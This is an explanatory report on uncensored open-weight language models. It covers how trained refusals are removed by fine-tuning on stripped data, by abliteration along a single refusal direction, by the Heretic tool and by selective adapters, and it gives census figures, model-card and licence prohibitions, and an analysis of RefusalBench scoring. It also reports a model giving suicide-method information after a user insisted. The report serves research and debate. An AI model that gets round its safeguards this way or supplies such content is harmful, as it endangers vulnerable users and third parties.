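# Which harms the makers of uncensored open-weight AI models still block

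## What uncensored models are and who makes them

An uncensored AI model is a language model that someone has deliberately altered or trained to refuse little or nothing. Most begin as open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers a prompt. Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Anyone can download one, run it on their own machine and change it, and many people have done so to remove the refusals.

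Uncensored models are still subject to some prohibitions, above all on sexual content involving children. These prohibitions may come from the description a maker publishes with a model, the model's training, remnants of the original lab's refusals, a paid service's filters, the rules of the site that hosts the download, or criminal law. Makers who dislike refusals on principle still keep a few, and their choices are evidence about which harms nearly everyone rejects. The strength of that evidence depends on who imposed each prohibition and why.

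### How a model comes to refuse

A lab first trains a model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse requests. The lab then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Most of these are questions paired with good answers, and some are harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The large companies employ large numbers of workers to teach their models when and how to refuse, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

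Many early open models learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Eric Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that their makers trained them on example answers written by ChatGPT, including its refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and how to word it. The results could be silly. In the training data of one such model, WizardLM, Hartford found a puzzle that asked for a short message hidden in a list of quotations about success, as a spy might hide it, and the stored answer declined to assist with espionage.

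A model learns this kind of refusal in training, and the habit is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The weights of a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude stay on the company's servers, where the company can add filters around the model and watch for abuse. A lab that publishes its weights cannot enforce filters on the copies people download or, as Michigan Public points out, see what people ask them. It also cannot stop people from retraining the model not to refuse.

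### Two routes to an uncensored model

One way to make an uncensored model is to train an existing one further. Hartford took the examples used to train an open model, removed the refusals and the answers that seemed biased, and trained on the rest the same way the original maker had. Hartford justifies this largely on the grounds of ownership, arguing that a program on a person's own computer should do what that person tells it to. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing refusals, which only stops teaching the model to refuse, from training on collections of harmful material, which aims to make the model better at producing such material.

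The other route, abliteration, edits a model's weights to suppress its general tendency to refuse, without retraining. It builds on work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one pattern of internal activity largely governed refusal in the chat models tested. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests largely stopped refusing, and when they induced it, models refused harmless requests too.

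Abliteration is therefore less selective than filtering training examples, which lets a model's maker keep the refusals they agree with. Ordinary abliteration targets refusal on any subject.

Removing a model's refusals has also become easy. Heretic, a free program that the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025, automates the process. Most people who want an altered model can simply download one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten base models and found that third parties had already published versions of nine with the refusals removed.

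### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed picture of who makes uncensored models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census that the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with 55 search terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known prolific producers had uploaded. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories (upload pages, each with its files and description). 10a Labs then used GPT-5, an AI model, to sort the candidates and discarded 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. The rest were blends of several models and sets of harmful training data.

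The copies matter because a full-size model is hard to run at home. Redistributors shrink models and repackage them in formats that work on an ordinary laptop, making an average of 2.4 copies per original. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only about a quarter of the producers also redistributed. Copying is far more concentrated than production, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and made 2,905 copies.

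The group that converts models gives less evidence than the other group of what its members approve of. One of those three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models of every sort, only 6% of them uncensored, and whoever runs it has probably formed no view on any particular refusal. The converted copies still make uncensored models hard to remove. Another of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but according to 10a Labs, copies of its work persist elsewhere.

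The tool Heretic raised the number of originals producers published each month, from about 89 in the 22 months before its release to about 338 in the four and a half months after. By early 2026, producers were using it to make 54% of new originals.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

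That last figure is uncertain because a single AI classifier sorted the applications in one pass, no human checked a sample of its results, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The definition of "malicious" covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could be read very broadly. The company classed all the other 1,232 applications as ambiguous, even document processors, and none as plainly harmless. With a different rubric, the figure could easily have been 15% or 40%.

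The count of models looks more reliable, because other people using other methods got similar numbers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July 2026 under the usual labels, and *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) found 8,159 in September with the word "abliterated" alone. Lin and colleagues counted more, 11,598, by tracing each model's parent models and training data. All 84 of the models they tested at random were uncensored. But they also counted models that never had any safeguards. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is an unaltered Mistral base model. It falls outside the definition used here, which requires a deliberate change or deliberate training.

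These are all counts of upload pages, and one set of weights can have many pages. The 10a Labs search also left out private collections and Chinese hosting sites such as ModelScope, and a keyword search tends to miss models whose makers did not advertise the changes they had made. Page counts also can't show what the models still refuse, which has to be learned by looking at particular makers or testing the models.

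### Hobbyists, companies and criminal sellers

Many producers are hobbyists. Robinson Labs, for example, is one self-funded person who works on business software by day and alters open models at night on a cluster of 15 machines. Others publish many models. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals during the census period, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies of them.

Nous Research, a serious company by the standards of the field, trained its Hermes 4 models on about five million examples, using 192 of Nvidia's B200 processors. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as "neutrally-aligned". But in November 2026 the company retrained an open model from Alibaba to reinforce what it calls Western values. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the share of answers adopting the Chinese state's account fell from 22% to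 about 1% on a test of 803 questions. The company argues that open weights protect the public against labs that all think alike, provided somebody can rework the weights.

Hartford's Dolphin project leaves more to the customer. Whoever deploys a Dolphin model writes its standing instructions, which are supposed to determine what it will and will not do. The model card (the description published with a model) for *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, published under the project's account, dphn, includes the line "You decide the alignment". Dolphin models power 30% of the applications in the 10a Labs census, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers them ready to install.

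That model card describes a joint project with Venice.ai, the largest business in this trade. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded Venice in 2024 to sell private access to more than 200 mainstream and uncensored models. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had over 3.5 million registered users and had raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The company says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. It also commissions models. Hartford made one for it from a Mistral model, and hobbyists then released 73 repackaged versions.

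Abliteration, a smaller start-up named after the technique, sells access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company markets the service to security testers, content-moderation teams and defence contractors.

Vendors on crime forums sell to different customers. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were also teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots marketed to criminals. These tools often use the same models as everyone else's. 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or the Dolphin model it commissioned.

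### Chosen, leftover and imposed prohibitions

An uncensored model may refuse a user's request, or it may disappear from the site that hosted it. These can have quite different causes, though to the user both just mean that something is unavailable.

A chosen block is a prohibition that a model's maker or vendor deliberately adds or keeps. Nous Research provides a well-documented example in RefusalBench, its test of how often a model refuses requests. The test has 166 prompts in 32 categories and normally awards points for answering. Teknium and colleagues reversed the scoring in three categories, so that a model earns points for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. This is strong evidence of what a company hostile to most refusals thinks a model should refuse, but it does not prove that Hermes 4 refuses such requests.

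A leftover refusal is one that survives from the original lab's training, either because the maker tried to remove it and failed or because the maker never checked for it. Abliteration is likely to leave some. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own internal pattern, though safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled other kinds, such as a model's admission that it can't do a task. Several components of refusal remained after ablation. Venice advertises that the Dolphin model it commissioned refuses only 2.2% of test requests. That 2.2% doesn't show what Venice disapproves of, because leftover refusals reflect the original lab's training and the limits of the removal method.

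Imposed prohibitions are set by a hosting site, a payment company or a legislature rather than by the model's maker. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive hacking. The creator clearly had no objection to that use, so Hugging Face was enforcing its own limit. It is uncertain what that limit is, because Stokel-Walker found other "unrestricted" models from the same account still on the site a month later, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed this model and left similar ones up.

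Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 will not write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Self-harm is also on the Nous list, so the two vendors may have independently decided to block it. But the outlet does not report whether Abliteration's block is in the model itself or on the company's servers. The block is evidence of the company's views if the company filters such requests on its servers, but not if Z.ai's training on self-harm happened to survive Abliteration's edit to the model.

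Makers may have mixed motives even for the blocks they choose. A vendor that bars sexual content involving children may be revolted by it, afraid of prosecution, or both, and the filter will look the same. A maker who notices a leftover refusal and decides to keep it has also made a choice, usually without telling anyone. The absence of a prohibition is even harder to interpret, because most producers in the census uploaded only one uncensored model, and Lin and colleagues found that the descriptions of open models are often incomplete. Publishing a single altered model with a two-line description does not mean that the maker approves of everything it will answer.

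## What makers forbid in model cards and licences

The easiest way to prohibit a use is to say so on the model card or in the licence, which does not change the weights. Many makers of uncensored models do not do this. Some do not mention the subject, and others tell users that they are responsible for whatever happens, a position that Eric Hartford set out in 2023 and that newer cards still repeat.

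### Hartford's argument

Hartford's essay explains how and why he made four uncensored models. He concedes at the start that a popular chatbot on a public website should resist answering questions about bombs and methamphetamine, and that refusals also protect the company running it legally and politically. But he objects to everyone having to live with the same refusals.

The early open models had copied their refusals from ChatGPT, which Hartford saw as leaning towards American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He thinks Muslims, Christians, Republicans and Democrats should each be able to have a model that suits them. He argues that there is no single correct "alignment" (the values and limits that training gives a model), and that even if there were, it need not be OpenAI's.

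Hartford also lists lawful uses that refusals get in the way of. A novelist may need a character who tortures people, and adults may want erotic role-play. Someone may be curious about how a bomb works, which he considers completely different from building one because "the knowledge itself is not illegal". He appeals to ownership too, saying that his toaster toasts when he wants it to and that he does not see why a model on his own computer should argue with him.

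Hartford wants whoever deploys a model to add the alignment, so they need to start with a model that has none. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, a critical article about the venture capital firm that paid for the computing behind his Dolphin model. He wanted service providers to control it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each run an AI that shared their views.

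This arrangement requires a service provider. The 404 Media reporter ran an early Dolphin model on his own machine and asked it about suicide methods. It first gave a warning and a hotline number, but answered when he insisted. Hartford leaves alignment to whoever deploys the model, and on a home computer that is the user. The person who most needs the limit would therefore have to add it, and may never do so.

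Hartford's models also reflect his own judgement more than the essay suggests. He removed "biased" answers from the training data as well as refusals, and a reader asked in the comments how he could identify bias without substituting his own. The essay doesn't answer this. A maker's choices can also change how much harmful help a user gets, even if, as Hartford pointed out to 404 Media, the information was already in the base model. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 models on 509 requests for harmful programming help, such as writing malware or getting round copy protection. Some fine-tunes did significantly worse than the models they came from, which the researchers attributed to design choices.

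### What the cards contain

Hartford added a warning based on this argument to his models. The card for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, published under his current account name, QuixiAI, states that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they would be with "any dangerous object such as a knife, gun, lighter, or car". It also states that publishing something the model wrote is the same as publishing it oneself. The card uses more dangerous objects than the essay's toaster as examples, but it still forbids nothing. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* has the same note.

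Newer makers have kept the idea. The Hugging Face card for *GRM 2.6 Opus Heretic MTP* describes the model as a tool without opinions and adds, "You supply the ethics." Hartford's plan for adding alignment later also survives. In the card for *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Abliterated* on the hosting service Friendli, the maker advises anyone offering the model to the public to put their own moderation in front of it.

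The table below compares ten cards, including Hartford's 13B card. Three others are from large or well-known producers: huihui-ai's *Qwen3 30B A3B abliterated*, Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* and the Venice role-play model from dphn. HauhauCS's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive* and OBLITERATUS's *gemma 4 E4B it OBLITERATED* are popular downloads. The card for NaniDAO's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-ablated-v1* is only a few lines long. VECTORVV1's *Gemma 4 12B* is a re-upload of another OBLITERATUS model, and users must accept terms before downloading drowzeys's *DeepSeek V4 Flash DSpark Abliterated Uncensored*. The tenth card is for the 33B model from WhiteRabbitNeo, a series for offensive and defensive cybersecurity. The ten cards are varied but not a random sample, so the proportions among them are a poor guide to the thousands of others.

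| Card | Forbidden uses it names | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| HauhauCS | None | None |
| dphn | None | None |
| Nous Research | None | None |
| QuixiAI | None | User responsible for use and for anything published |
| huihui-ai | None | User "solely responsible"; must accept warnings before download |
| NaniDAO | None | Maker takes no responsibility |
| OBLITERATUS | Only harming "real people", in general terms | User solely responsible; maker not liable |
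| VECTORVV1 | Harassment, fraud, non-consensual intimate imagery, content exploiting minors | User responsible; maker not liable |
| drowzeys | Sexual exploitation or endangerment of minors; promoting suicide or self-harm; harassment, doxxing or fraud against real people; anything illegal where the user lives | User accountable, including for dangerous recipes |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | Exploiting or harming minors; military use; harassment; harmful falsehoods; misuse of personal data; some kinds of discrimination; anything illegal | User must cover the makers' legal costs |

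Six of the ten name no forbidden use, and three of those six have no disclaimer either. One of those three, HauhauCS, has the most popular model, with about 1.3 million downloads in a month, compared with 317 for VECTORVV1's and 51 for WhiteRabbitNeo's. People surely choose a model for its quality rather than its terms, and WhiteRabbitNeo's is old. But someone who downloads a popular uncensored model may well never see a written prohibition.

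Makers may leave prohibitions out of their model cards for different reasons. dphn appears to do so on principle, since it promises in its card that Dolphin will not impose its ethics on the user. HauhauCS may not have thought about it, although it mentions a planned "Balanced" version that would keep some unspecified guardrails. Nous Research describes Hermes 4 in its card as "aligned to you" and cites the model's RefusalBench score as proof, but does not mention that the company's own scoring rewards refusal in three categories. Evidently, a maker can hold firm views on what a model should refuse without including any of them in the card.

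The three makers who name specific uses all forbid exploiting minors and harassing other people. Only drowzeys mentions suicide and self-harm, and only VECTORVV1's card lists intimate images made without consent. None of the three specifically forbids hacking or instructions for weapons. WhiteRabbitNeo, which bars military use, advertises its model for offensive security work.

The drowzeys page bans sexual content involving children but lets users decide whether to generate recipes or knowledge for making harmful substances. Its list of prohibited uses includes an item on such substances, but the item only has the user agree that the information is "your own input and responsibility".

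These prohibitions may not reflect their makers' considered moral judgement. OBLITERATUS produced quite different cards for two sizes of the same Google model. One has the list in the table, which VECTORVV1 copied, and the other has a single line asking users not to harm real people, followed by "Don't be that person." According to the second card, an AI agent did nearly all the work on that model from fewer than ten human prompts and wrote the card without being asked. Whoever runs OBLITERATUS may agree with all of that disclaimer, but it is poor evidence of what they believe.

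Some makers use the card as a product label, which tells users what they are getting but doesn't commit them to anything. DavidAU's collection *Grand Horror 16.5B+ Horror and Fiction Generation* has notes about swearing and hardcore horror. SicariusSicariiStuff rates a small role-play model 4.5 out of 10 for how uncensored it is, on a card that survives in an altered copy on Hugging Face. ArRENCE AI's *Qwen2.5 14B OBLITERATED* is "solely for research and entertainment purposes", which excludes very few uses. DuoNeural asks for responsible use of *Gemma 4-12B-IT Abliterated* (2026) and lists its purposes as research, security testing and creative work.

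### What a licence term can do

A licence sets the conditions on which an owner lets others use something. It doesn't change a model's weights, so the model will answer the same questions under a strict licence as under a loose one. The owner also can't see what happens on other people's machines. If a breach comes to light, the licence gives the owner grounds to withdraw permission, ask a hosting site to remove the model, or sue. Those grounds are uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

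Some of the strictest terms on uncensored models come from the original lab. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from creating malware and from any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". On an ordinary reading, trained refusals are a safety measure, so making an abliterated Llama 4, which removes them, would breach the policy. A maker could argue that the phrase means filters and access controls, but that seems the weaker reading, since refusals are the main safety measure that comes with downloadable weights.

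Uncensored versions of earlier Llama models are publicly available under Meta's licence labels. Featherless' *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct 128K Abliterated* (2026) lists one that SicariusSicariiStuff published in January 2026. Earlier Llama releases had their own policies, so the Llama 4 wording doesn't settle whether that model is in breach.

Licence terms inherited from a base model reveal little about the maker of the new model. Featherless' *Hermes 4 70B* has a Llama 3 licence label because Nous Research built that size on Llama, but it built the 14B version on Alibaba's Qwen. A company can therefore release two models with the same philosophy under different restrictions.

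Makers who build on Google's Gemma disagree about which licence they have inherited. OBLITERATUS lists its Gemma 4 base as Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that has no list of forbidden uses. VECTORVV1 copied text that refers to a Gemma licence, and the maker of *gemma 4 12B it abliterix* tells users to comply with the Gemma Terms of Use. At least one of these makers is wrong, unless Google licensed the two sizes differently.

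Removing a model's refusals does not breach a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. HauhauCS's model is under Apache 2.0, according to a copy of its card on GitCode, and the maker of the altered DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 lists its base under MIT. drowzeys bans "any use prohibited by the upstream DeepSeek license", but this rules out no uses if the same MIT terms cover the DeepSeek model that drowzeys altered.

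Makers can add their own restrictions, and WhiteRabbitNeo has done so repeatedly. Much of its list reads like standard licence text, but the company has attached usage restrictions to both a Llama 2-licensed model and its DeepSeek-based model. A re-upload on Hugging Face also has them on top of Apache 2.0, which doesn't require them, so the company chose to add them.

Enforcing these terms is generally up to whoever granted the licence. Meta could enforce the Llama terms and WhiteRabbitNeo the terms it added, but a victim of harassment would usually need some other legal claim. The drowzeys form collects each applicant's name, email address and reason for wanting the model, but the maker can't see what applicants do afterwards. A hosting site can act faster by removing a model, as Hugging Face did when it applied its own limit to the hacking version of GLM-5.3.

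Disclaimers are also weak because they are agreements between maker and user, so they do not bind a prosecutor or an injured third party. WhiteRabbitNeo's terms also require the user to pay if somebody sues the makers, but the makers can recover only what the user can afford.

### Where the knife comparison fails

Hartford's comparison works fairly well for information. An explanation of how malware spreads can help an attacker or a defender, and it does no harm until somebody chooses to act on it. The law can punish that choice without punishing people who were only curious.

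The comparison with guns and cars supports less than Hartford wants, because many countries regulate guns heavily and drivers need licences. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had GPT-4 attack his essay and then defend it. In the attack, GPT-4 wrote that hate groups could use such models, and that a toaster has no far-reaching effects on society. In the defence, it wrote that people may drive cars, subject to rules, and are held responsible when they break them. Hartford called his own side "stronger and, of course, correct", but this defence supports rules on uncensored models as much as it supports allowing them.

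Suicide fits the comparison less well. The information may be legal, but the user is the person at risk, and telling someone in a crisis that they are responsible for the outcome protects only the maker. This may be why drowzeys forbids content promoting self-harm but leaves dangerous recipes to the user's conscience.

Harassment, fraud and non-consensual sexual imagery harm people who never agreed to any terms. Much of the damage comes when somebody sends or posts the result, so Hartford's line about publishing covers part of the problem. But a fake nude of a real person is ready to be used against them as soon as it is made, and it has far fewer innocent uses than a chemistry lesson.

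The comparison with a knife, which is legal to own but may later be used in a crime, does not hold for sexual content involving children. Where the law covers such material, possessing it is itself a crime, so a model that answers a request for it produces something illegal to possess. Countries differ over whether the law covers written text and wholly artificial images.

Hartford's defence of curiosity does not cover sexual material about children, because it depends on the knowledge being legal. His warning that users are responsible for what they ask is still true, but here it gives the maker no reason to leave the request unblocked. Blocking questions about malware hinders some defenders and students, but blocking sexual material about children affects lawful users very little, unless the block is so crude that it also stops a novelist writing about abuse or a survivor describing it.

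## What makers train models to refuse or leave out of the data

A maker who wants to build a prohibition into a model has to train it to refuse the subject or keep the subject out of the training data. Both take more work than adding a sentence to a model card, so they should be better evidence of what the maker cares about. The clearest example is the list of exceptions in Nous Research's test, RefusalBench, although the published scores don't show whether the company's own models follow it.

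### Three exceptions in a test that rewards answering

Nous wrote RefusalBench to evaluate Hermes 4, the family of models it released in August 2025. The benchmark rewards refusing in three of its 32 categories and answering in the rest. Teknium and colleagues chose the categories from requests that leading models typically refuse and wrote the 166 prompts by hand. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response is a refusal, and the published score is an average over five runs.

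The first of the three exceptions, "minor specific harm", almost certainly means harm specific to people under 18 rather than slight harm, since the other two are trafficking and suicide. Teknium and colleagues do not define it further. Sexual content about children must be the main case, but the category could also include grooming or physical abuse.

The second exception is exploitation and human trafficking, whose victims are often adults. None of the ten model cards compared above lists it as a forbidden use. The third exception is suicide and self-harm, which one of those cards lists.

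Nous uses the test to advertise how little Hermes refuses, and it could more simply have rewarded every answer, without these three exceptions. Fear of prosecution or bad publicity may have played a part, but the company evidently accepted some of that risk in the other 29 categories, so fear alone probably doesn't explain the exceptions.

Teknium and colleagues do not name the other 29 categories. Weapons, drugs and hacking are very probably among them, because leading models usually refuse such requests and none of the three exceptions covers them. If so, Nous rewards models for answering those requests. Sexual content about a real adult who has not consented is harder to place. It might count as exploitation, or it might belong to a category where refusing loses points.

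### What a RefusalBench score can show

The largest Hermes 4 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 57.1 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and 43.2 when it did not. xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.67, and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight OpenAI models, scored 4.79.

The three reversed categories make these scores harder to interpret than a simple refusal rate. If every category counts equally, a model that never refuses gets full marks in 29 categories and none in the other three, so it scores 29/32, or 90.6 out of 100. A model that always refuses scores 3/32, or 9.4. To score 100, a model has to answer everything in the 29 ordinary categories and refuse everything in the three reversed ones.

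On that assumption, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which scored 5.60, both did worse than a program that refuses every request. One explanation is that the categories do not count equally. They can't all be the same size, because 166 prompts do not divide evenly into 32 categories, and if each prompt has equal weight, a smaller category counts for less. The gpt-oss-20b score of 4.79 corresponds to about eight of the 166 prompts. If that model refused everything, the three exceptions would contain only about eight prompts in total, compared with 15 or 16 if the categories were equal in size.

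Another explanation is that Sonnet 4 did not count some good responses as refusals. If a user writes about wanting to die, a model may respond with sympathy, suggest a crisis line and withhold any information about methods. Because the model has not refused to talk, a judge looking for refusals might record the response as an answer, and the model would lose the point. If the exceptions do contain 15 or 16 prompts, gpt-oss-20b must have lost the point on about half of them, either this way or by actually answering.

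Both explanations could be partly right. Teknium and colleagues released the responses they logged in their evaluations, so a reader could probably find out by going through them. If the judge did penalise supportive responses, RefusalBench gives better scores to curt refusals in the category where they may do the most harm.

The three exceptions also have little influence on the total. If *a* is the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and *r* is the share of requests it refuses in the three exceptions, then with equal weights:

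score = (29*a* + 3*r*) / 32

A score of 57.1 could come from a model that refuses everything in the three exceptions and answers 52.7% of the ordinary requests, or from one that refuses nothing in the exceptions and answers 63.0%. Only a score above 90.6 would prove that a model refuses any of the requests Nous wants it to refuse, and no published Hermes score is close to that.

By the same calculation, Hermes 4 refuses much more than its advertising suggests. Even on the more generous figure of 63.0%, it refused 37% of the requests that Nous wanted it to answer, so the company's three exceptions can't explain most of its refusals.

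Nous has also published scores for smaller and later models. The table includes Qwen3 14B, Alibaba's finished version of the model that Nous built Hermes 4 14B on.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | 72.29 | 74.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |

Nous Research built Hermes 4.3, a later model, on a base model from ByteDance. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous claims the best RefusalBench result among popular open and closed models. The scores come from the model card, which survives in a copy, genevaquant's *Hermes 4.3 36B*. In the card, Nous compares the new result with a "previous best of 59.5%" from Hermes 4 70B. But Teknium and colleagues had already reported 74.3 for the 14B model, so the improvement over the previous best was 0.3 points.

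The card also mislabels the scores as "% of Questions Answered", even though refusing a request about harming a child raises the score. A reader would reasonably conclude that Hermes 4.3 answers three quarters of all the questions in the test and that Nous Research approves of every answer. The company similarly advertises Hermes 4 14B as helpful "without censorship". It may have thought that mentioning exceptions would weaken its marketing, or someone may have chosen the column heading carelessly.

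The maker of *Hermes 4.3* promotes it for answering about three quarters of the requests in RefusalBench. But according to the card for an abliterated copy, the original model refused 78 of 100 test requests in Heretic, the tool used to make the copy, while the altered version refused four. The RefusalBench and Heretic results for the original do not contradict each other, because the two tests use different requests.

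If Nous succeeded in training Hermes 4.3 to refuse certain requests about children, the maker of this copy may have removed those refusals along with others. The card does not give the subjects of the four refusals that remain.

### Whether Hermes 4 learned the exceptions

Nous could easily have used RefusalBench in training. The test runs on Atropos, the company's software for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Teknium and colleagues point out that a test and a training environment are the same thing, since each sets a task and scores the result, and they used Atropos for both. Their name for the reversed scoring, "conditional reward inversion", also comes from the vocabulary of training.

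However, Teknium and colleagues appear to have used RefusalBench only for testing. They introduce it as part of their evaluation, and its code is in a folder of evaluation environments. To make the training data, they used Atropos for rejection sampling, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and only the attempts that pass an automatic check are kept. The environments they describe for this purpose cover answer formats, detailed instructions, reasoning puzzles, structured data and the use of software tools. None concerns refusal. The list is incomplete, since they describe only "a few" of the environments and used roughly a thousand task-specific checks, but nothing in their account connects RefusalBench with training.

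They don't appear to have filtered the data by subject either. They took passages from large collections of web text and had AI models turn these into new tasks and answers. The filters they describe for the web text remove near-duplicates and incomplete or badly formatted passages. Another model then graded the answers, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone.

It is unclear where Hermes 4's refusals came from. Nous built the 14B version on Alibaba's base model, which lacks the refusal training of the finished Qwen3, so many of its refusals probably came from Nous's own examples. These included much of the data for the previous Hermes, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the new answers. The updated R1 scored only 16.7 on RefusalBench, which means it refuses most such requests. If some of R1's refusals got into the five million examples, Hermes 4 would have learned to refuse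 things that nobody at Nous objects to, much as the early open models learned ChatGPT's refusals. This is a guess, but it would explain why Hermes 4 refuses so much beyond Nous's three exceptions.

The choice of base model may matter too. Nous trained Hermes 4.3 with the same recipe as Hermes 4, but used more data and a different base model. Hermes 4.3's score without reasoning was at least 25 points higher than any Hermes 4 model's.

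Reasoning also changes what the models refuse. With the same weights, Hermes 4 14B scored 74.3 with reasoning and 39.9 without. Reasoning should not have made that much difference if the model had learned a firm list of forbidden subjects. Teknium and colleagues also found that Hermes 4 changes its behaviour more readily than other large open models when an operator changes its standing instructions. Even if Nous did train the three exceptions into Hermes 4, they might not hold in every setting.

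### Lifting one prohibition and keeping the rest

Some makers choose which refusals to remove. One, who uses the name Ilya626, made an adapter for Google's Gemma 4 12B. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights. Ilya626 wanted the adapter to make Gemma more willing to help with computer security, both attack and defence, while keeping its other refusals.

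In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, Abliterlitics, a project that analyses altered models, compared the original model with twelve altered versions, including this adapter. The project ran the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public set sorted by category, and had another AI model judge whether each response complied. The table shows how many requests the original and the adapted model complied with.

| HarmBench category | Requests | Original model | With adapter |
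|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 7 | 24 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 3 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 18 | 25 |
| Copyright | 100 | 56 | 38 |

The adapter more than tripled compliance on cybercrime, though the model still refused 43 of the 67 requests. Compliance stayed at zero for harassment and harmful content, and for chemical and biological weapons it rose by only two requests. Abliterlitics concludes that the adapter kept "every other safety wall at base level".

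That is a little generous, since compliance rose by seven requests on misinformation and three on illegal activity, and fell by 18 on copyright, probably unintentionally. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with refusal, because the original model gave no final answer to 58 of the 400 requests, while the adapted model always gave one. HarmBench also has no separate category for sexual content involving children, so the results reveal very little about the most common prohibition among makers.

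Still, the adapter shows that a maker can loosen one prohibition and keep most of the others roughly where they were. A maker who wants a model to help with hacking but refuse to help with chemical weapons can get roughly that. Ilya626 reports that a typical training run for a model of this size took about seven hours on a single graphics card, so even a hobbyist can be selective. Makers who remove every refusal therefore have a weaker case for saying that they had no practical way to keep particular ones, even if ordinary abliteration is imprecise.

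Most makers probably reject this option because being selective takes much more work than running Heretic, not because they object to it on principle. A selective maker has to decide what to allow, collect suitable examples and test the result.

Ilya626 also made a broader adapter, which raised compliance to 79.5% across all of HarmBench. With that adapter, Gemma still refused all three requests to persuade someone to commit suicide. In a comment that Abliterlitics published with the results, Ilya626 reports leaving several categories out of the training prompts on purpose, "because I saw no useful application for them". Ilya626 does not name the categories in the comment. Suicide may have been one of them, or the adapter may have failed to remove those refusals.

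A maker who leaves a subject out in this way keeps the refusals Google had already trained into the model and adds none. Without the comment, nobody could tell whether the maker had kept those refusals on purpose or failed to remove them. Ilya626 adds that a small amount of further training could usually change the refusals that remain.

Ilya626's stated reason, that certain answers have no use, is also weaker than a moral objection to giving them. Either reason would rule out a request to talk someone into suicide. Hacking is useful by Ilya626's standard because people do security work for a living, which may be why computer security got its own adapter.

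### Keeping children out of the training data

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so other people can remove the refusal and get at it. Leaving material out of the training data is meant to prevent the model from gaining the ability at all. Makers of image generators, which learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, have found this approach especially attractive.

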